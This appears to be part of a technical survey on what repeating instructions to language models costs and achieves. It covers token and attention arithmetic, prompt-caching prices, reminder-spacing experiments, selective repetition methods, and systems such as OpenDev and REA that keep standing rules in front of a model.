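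Another option is to keep the final message the same and replace the stored history. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* describes such a test, run after other experiments had ruled out position numbers as the cause of the collapse. The researchers played a model the same 90 seconds of audio, once with an empty history and once after a long conversation. The entropy of its output, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 0.28 with the empty history and 7.76 after the conversation. VerIFY's edited replies were a version of this test for instructions. Another run, with neutral text of the same length as the history, would show how much of the loss remains when there are no earlier replies to copy.

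## What repeating an instruction costs, and cheaper substitutes

Repeating an instruction often helps, but Gavin and colleagues warned that it would make models much more expensive to run. A few reminders in a long document add only about 1% to the input, while repeating a long instruction before each of many short questions can make the input five times as long. In conversations, reusing stored computation can cut the price of reminders by more than 90%.

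### Copies in a single prompt

Suppose a prompt has N questions of q tokens each and an instruction of I tokens. Stating the instruction once takes I + Nq tokens, and stating it before every question takes N(I + q), so repetition adds (N − 1)I tokens. When N is large, repetition makes the prompt about 1 + I/q times as long. The relative increase therefore depends on the instruction's length relative to a question's, and hardly at all on the number of questions.

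The longest LongIns exams have about 231 questions of 71 tokens. This table shows the effect of three instruction lengths, the middle one being about the average for a task description in Super-NaturalInstructions:

| Instruction | Tokens, stated once | Tokens, before each question | Increase in tokens | Increase in attention work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 16,431 | 23,331 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
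| 75 tokens | 16,476 | 33,726 | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |
| 300 tokens | 16,701 | 85,701 | 5.1 times | 26 times |

Attention work grows faster because a prompt of L tokens needs L(L + 1)/2 comparisons between tokens, so doubling its length roughly quadruples them. The rest of the computation treats each token separately, so it only doubles, and it makes up most of the total in short prompts. When Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, doubled prompts that averaged 236 tokens, the total computation for reading them grew by a factor of 2.03, although attention work quadrupled. In very long prompts, the total gets closer to the figures in the last column.

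Customers pay by the token, so their bills follow the smaller increase. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the exam costs 13 cents with one copy of the 300-token instruction and 69 cents with 231 copies. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, both versions cost 20 cents more, and the ratio between them falls from 5.1 to 2.7. The choice of model affects the bill far more than the layout does. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of this size, so even the longer exam costs less than a cent to read.

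### Fewer copies, further apart

Repeating the instruction before every question may be unnecessary. Placing the 300-token instruction before every tenth question makes the exam 23,601 tokens long, 41% longer than with one copy, and keeps every question within 639 tokens of the nearest copy. Nobody seems to have tested this on LongIns, but Agrawal, Gao and Gajek (2024), in *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?*, tested much wider spacing on long documents.

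In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 received a question, a document of up to 80,000 tokens, and the question again. The version with reminders also repeated the question and its instructions every 10,000 tokens inside the document. At 80,000 tokens, the reminders added about 1.15% to the input and nothing to the output.

In the published scores, averaged over the four sets of questions, the reminders raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 1.8 points in documents of 20,000 tokens, 10.2 points at 40,000 and 5.8 points at 80,000. For Claude 2.1, the gains were 5.6, 13.1 and 10.8 points. Both models gained the most at 40,000 tokens.

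Agrawal and colleagues also varied the reminders, using GPT-4 Turbo and documents of 40,000 tokens. These are averages over the same four sets:

| Reminders inside the document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| Every 20,000 tokens | 76.3 |
| Every 10,000 tokens | 78.5 |
| Every 5,000 tokens | 76.1 |
| All placed at the start | 68.8 |
| Spread out, but only pointing back to the original instructions | 72.9 |
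| Only before the relevant passages | 80.8 |

This is some of the best evidence that the distance between an instruction and its input matters. Every version ends with the question, so the distance from the instruction to the answer never changes. The number of copies can't explain the gain either, because extra copies at the start did almost nothing.

The reminders contain the question, so it may be the question, rather than the instruction, that has to be close to the passage. A single reminder in the middle of a long document also stands out, and could help by marking where the answer is. In three of the four sets, the researchers put the answer at a multiple of 10,000 tokens, exactly where the reminders were. Agrawal and colleagues note that a spacing of 20,000 tokens guarantees a nearby reminder in only half of these cases. That spacing still kept about four-fifths of the gain, which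 is more than it should have kept if only closeness mattered.

They got better results by moving the relevant input closer to the instruction. In a first request, which included reminders, the model selected up to five relevant passages, and in a second it answered from those alone. At 80,000 tokens, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's average score from 59.3 to 77.9 and Claude 2.1's from 55.3 to 69.4. This took one more request and about 40 more output tokens per question. The method suits questions that a few passages can answer, but not a task like the teacher's, where every answer needs checking.

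Both models date from 2023, and their scores without reminders fell steeply with length. A current model that loses less has less to regain.

### Repeating the whole prompt or selected words

The simplest substitute is to send the entire prompt twice. Leviathan and colleagues tested this in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and seven sets of questions. They asked multiple-choice questions both with the options last and with the options first, which made 70 comparisons. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt produced a statistically significant gain in 47 comparisons and a significant loss in none.

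The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would also have produced a few losses. The total is also somewhat inflated because 14 of the 70 comparisons used two tasks that the researchers designed to show the method's usefulness. In one, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. If all 14 were wins, the method won 33 of the 56 comparisons on standard tests.

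Replacing the second copy with an equal length of full stops didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from the longer prompt. It probably comes from the order of the text, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Gains were larger when the options came before the question, which fits both this explanation and Ok and Lee's results.

The benefit nearly vanished when models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because such models already repeat the request themselves. Many current models reason by default, so repetition is now mostly useful for quick answers from models with reasoning switched off.

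Repeating the whole prompt doubles the input but doesn't lengthen the answer, and it measurably slowed only the two Claude models, on very long requests. For the exam with a 300-token instruction, it would take 33,402 tokens, compared with 85,701 for repeating the instruction before each question. It uses fewer tokens whenever the instruction is longer than about one question. However, the questions are as far from the instruction in the second copy as in the first, so this wouldn't help if the instruction has to be close to each question. The tests also used mostly short prompts and measured whether models answered correctly, not whether they followed a standing rule.

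Widjaja and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from repeating only part of the prompt. Their method, PartRep, picks the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, on the theory that the rest of the text already implies the others. A token's score is

surprise = −log P(token | all earlier tokens)

Computing the token scores exactly would require running the whole model on the prompt first. Instead, a small added network uses the model's middle layers to estimate which tokens score highest. The top 15% then go at the end of the prompt, after an instruction to focus on them.

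On seven question sets, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with PartRep. PartRep used 59.4% as much memory for stored tokens as full repetition and 79% as much computation to read the prompt. That was still 60% more computation than without repetition, for a gain of 1.4 points.

The results on longer prompts are weaker than Widjaja and colleagues suggest. At 16,000 tokens, the score was 72.3% with or without full repetition and 73.2% with PartRep. With 1,300 questions or fewer, that 0.9-point gain could easily be chance.

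PartRep is also poorly suited to instructions. The words that change a rule's meaning, such as "not" or "unless", may be easy to predict, in which case PartRep leaves them out. A developer already knows which text is the instruction and can repeat that. The method also needs separate training for each model and access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial models.

### Reminders in a conversation

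In a conversation, the cost of a reminder depends on whether it stays in the history. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that a model retains no information between requests, so the application resends the system prompt and all earlier messages with each new message. The tokens of a reminder that stays in the history therefore count as input in every later request.

Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, works out what this does to the total. If each exchange adds h tokens, request k contains about kh tokens of conversation, and T requests contain

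h + 2h + … + Th = hT(T + 1)/2

The total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of exchanges, T. A system prompt of I tokens adds I × T tokens, because each request includes it once.

Now suppose the application repeats the system prompt's instruction in every exchange after the first. If the reminders stay in the history, the second request contains one reminder, the third contains two, and the last contains T − 1. They add

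I × (1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = I·T(T − 1)/2

If the application deletes each reminder after the model replies, every request after the first contains only one reminder, so the reminders add I(T − 1) in total.

A conversation with a 1,000-token instruction and 50 exchanges of 500 tokens uses 687,500 input tokens without reminders. Reminders that stay in the history add 1,225,000 tokens, making the total 2.8 times as large. Reminders that the application deletes add 49,000, making the total 1.07 times as large. In both cases, the model has a recent copy of the instruction each time it replies.

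### What prompt caching changes

Much of this repeated input costs far less than the list price. Later text can't affect earlier tokens, so when two requests begin with exactly the same text, the model computes the same results for that text. A provider can store and reuse those results, which is known as prompt caching. If one word changes, the model has to process that word and everything after it again.

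Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude models in December 2026. Storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth, or 20 cents per million tokens, on Claude Fable 5.2. Each use renews the five minutes at no extra charge.

Other companies offer similar discounts. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 to store them in the cache and $1 to read them from it. Its cheaper GPT-6 Sol had the same 90% discount, according to OpenAI's rate table. In October, Google charged a tenth of the usual input price for cached input to Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus 50 cents per million tokens per hour of storage.

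The table applies these prices to the 50-exchange conversation, assuming that each request reads the earlier conversation from the cache and stores the new part, and that GPT-6 Astra's cache works the same way. It leaves out the cost of the replies.

| Reminders | Input tokens | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, caching | GPT-6 Astra, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 687,500 | $5.50 | $0.39 | $0.99 |
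| Deleted after use | 736,500 | $5.89 | $0.78 | $1.48 |
| Kept in the history | 1,912,500 | $15.30 | $1.12 | $2.78 |

Caching cuts the price of kept reminders on Fable 5.2 from $9.80 to 73 cents for the whole conversation, but they remain about as expensive relative to a conversation without reminders. Deleted reminders become relatively more expensive. With caching they double the cost of the input, while without it they add 7%, because each one is new text at full price and caching makes nearly everything else cheap. Including the replies reduces these differences. If each reply is 300 tokens long, the replies add 60 cents whether reminders are kept, deleted or not used, and kept reminders then raise the total by 73% and deleted ones by 40%.

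An application can easily lose these savings. Anthropic stores text only up to a marked point, and its automatic setting puts the mark at the end of the request. If the request ends with a reminder that the application later deletes, the stored text never matches the next request. The developer then pays the storage price for the entire conversation on almost every request, and the 50 exchanges cost over $7, more than six times as much as keeping the reminders. To keep the savings, the developer has to place the mark just before the reminder.

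Slow replies from the user also raise the cost. If each one takes more than five minutes, the cache expires every time and the conversation without reminders costs $6.88. Storing the cache for an hour, at twice the normal input price, reduces that to 55 cents.

The cost of changing an instruction also depends on where it is. The system prompt comes first, so Anthropic warns that editing it invalidates everything cached after it. By the last exchange in the example, an edit would require storing 26,000 tokens again, which costs 26 cents. If the 1,000-token instruction were added as a new message instead, that request would cost about 2 cents. Claude Code does this when it switches to its planning mode. The new message also puts the instruction close to the next reply.

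In a new exam, caching doesn't help with any copy of the instruction after the first. Those copies follow a question that has changed, so they cost the full price. If the questions don't depend on one another, it is better to send each in its own request. This takes the same N(I + q) tokens as putting a copy before each question, but each request can reuse the cached instruction.

For a 1,000-token instruction and 231 questions on Fable 5.2, a single prompt with 231 copies of the instruction would cost about $1.98, a single prompt with one copy 14 cents, and 231 separate requests 19 cents. Separate requests also avoid the long context and require 231 times fewer attention comparisons than the prompt with 231 copies, before counting any savings from the cache. However, the cache becomes available only once the first response has started, so the application can't send all the requests at once.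 The newest Claude models also don't cache a beginning shorter than 512 tokens, so separate requests with a 300-token instruction would cost 69 cents in total. Adding worked examples to bring the instruction up to 512 tokens would lower that to 16 cents.

Gavin and colleagues were therefore right that repetition is expensive in prompts like theirs, where the instruction is about as long as a question or longer and all the text is new. It is also expensive in a long conversation that keeps every reminder and misses the cache. It is cheap when the instruction is short, the copies are far apart or the application deletes them.

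### Reminders when something goes wrong

An application can save more tokens by repeating instructions only when the model seems to need a reminder. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), does this. In sessions with more than 15 tool calls, the agent would stop following system prompt rules, such as running the tests after every edit. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns wasted tokens on rules that didn't apply at the time.

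OpenDev instead checks for eight situations before each call to the model, including a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items still on the to-do list. When one occurs, OpenDev adds a short message about it to the end of the conversation. The message about unfinished work, for example, lists the remaining items.

Five of these reminders, at 50 tokens each, would add less than 2% to the input if they stayed in the history for all 50 exchanges of the earlier example. They also leave the cached text unchanged.

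Bui reports that when building OpenDev, specific advice, such as to read the file again before retrying an edit, worked better than a general request to try again. Bui also found that models complied noticeably more often when the reminder arrived as a user message rather than a system message. Without a limit on repetition, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them, so OpenDev now gives at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about the same error, then accepts the agent's decision.

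This is all a designer's account, with no controlled test or compliance figures. Bui attributes the failures to attention fading with distance but didn't measure attention. The failures may also occur because agents in long sessions have more of their own mistakes to copy. *The Compliance Gap*'s tests of corrections after a violation give the approach some support, as does VerIFY.

The approach works only for failures that a program can detect, such as an unfinished to-do list, and not for ones like an explanation that is too technical for its reader. A program that can detect a violation can often prevent it too. OpenDev could keep the session open while items remain, which would be more reliable than a reminder, but an agent that can't finish an item would then be stuck.

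### Keeping standing rules apart from the history

Another option is to shorten the history but always keep the instructions. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, built a system called REA that does this in three steps:

1. A small model reads each user message and decides whether it contains a rule for all later replies, such as a word limit. If so, the message goes into a store that the main model reads at the start of every request.
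2. A compressor turns each of the main model's replies into eight vectors, which take up as much room as eight tokens.
3. For each new message, REA compares the earlier exchanges with it. It includes closely related ones in full, moderately related ones with the reply compressed, and leaves out the rest.

The store is necessary because a rule rarely resembles the question it applies to. A request to begin every reply with the letter "o" has nothing in common with a question about sport, so a search for related exchanges won't find it. Hong and colleagues tested several versions on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and scored how well it kept to an instruction from the start of the conversation:

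| What the model reads | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| The full history | 5.76 |
| All exchanges, with replies compressed | 7.37 |
| Only related exchanges, no store of rules | 1.95 |
| Related exchanges and the store (full REA) | 8.18 |
| The store, with all the model's replies kept | 6.63 |
| The store, with all the model's replies left out | 7.89 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the benefit has little to do with choosing the right exchanges. Leaving out the model's own replies while keeping the rules scored 7.89, close to the full system's 8.18. This fits the earlier evidence that models copy their own mistakes. Leaving out the replies would be a much simpler method for tasks where the model doesn't need its previous answers.

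REA also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds in conversations of more than 60 turns. In two-turn conversations, the average rose from 10.6 to 11.8 seconds, because the extra steps take time and there is little history to remove.

The weak point is the small model that looks for rules. In a test on 418 messages, it found 89% of the standing rules, and 38% of the messages it flagged weren't standing rules. Missing a rule lowers adherence far more than storing an unnecessary message. When Hong and colleagues removed the true rules from the store, adherence fell to about 2.0, but adding an irrelevant message lowered it only to about 7.7. If a user gives five rules and the model has an 89% chance of finding each one, it will find all five just over half the time. A developer can avoid this problem for rules in the system prompt by keeping that prompt in every request.

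REA's published update rule only adds to the store. If a user first asks for replies under 200 words and later asks for longer ones, both instructions will appear in every request from then on.

The savings from a short context may not carry over to commercial models either. Dadhich, whose company sells a system for managing context, calculates that resending a full history takes about 6 times as many tokens over 100 exchanges as a fixed context of 4,000 tokens, and 13 times as many over 200. But a full history can use the cache, whereas a context that changes with every question can't. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input for 100 exchanges costs about $1 with a cached full history and $3.20 with a new 4,000-token context each time. The full history remains cheaper up to about 540 exchanges at those prices, and up to about 135 at GPT-6 Astra's. Better compliance and faster replies are therefore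 stronger reasons than cost to shorten the history.

People who use a commercial model can usually change only the prompt, but those who run their own models can also change how the model handles an instruction. For example, they can use split-softmax or train the model on prompts with the instruction last.

### Costs that don't appear on the bill

In the 50-exchange conversation, the original instruction and the reminders kept in the conversation make up 50,000 of the 75,000 tokens in the last request, so two-thirds of what the model reads is the same text repeated. The conversation also reaches any length limit sooner. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and this conversation would pass that length at the 67th exchange with the reminders, compared with the 199th without them.

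A reminder can also distract the model. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is why reminders every 5,000 tokens did slightly worse than reminders every 10,000, though the 2.4-point difference is small for a test with 250 cases in each set. The loops Bui saw are a more serious example, because the reminders stopped the agent from working.

Greater compliance can come with worse answers, as it did in the sycophancy tests and in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Developers who add reminders should check answer quality as well as compliance.

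Copies also make an instruction harder to change. If the history contains 30 reminders of an old rule, a new rule conflicts with all of them. Deleting the reminders would remove the conflict, but the model would then have to reprocess everything after the first deleted copy at full price. If the application instead deletes each reminder after the model replies, the new rule conflicts only with the original instruction.
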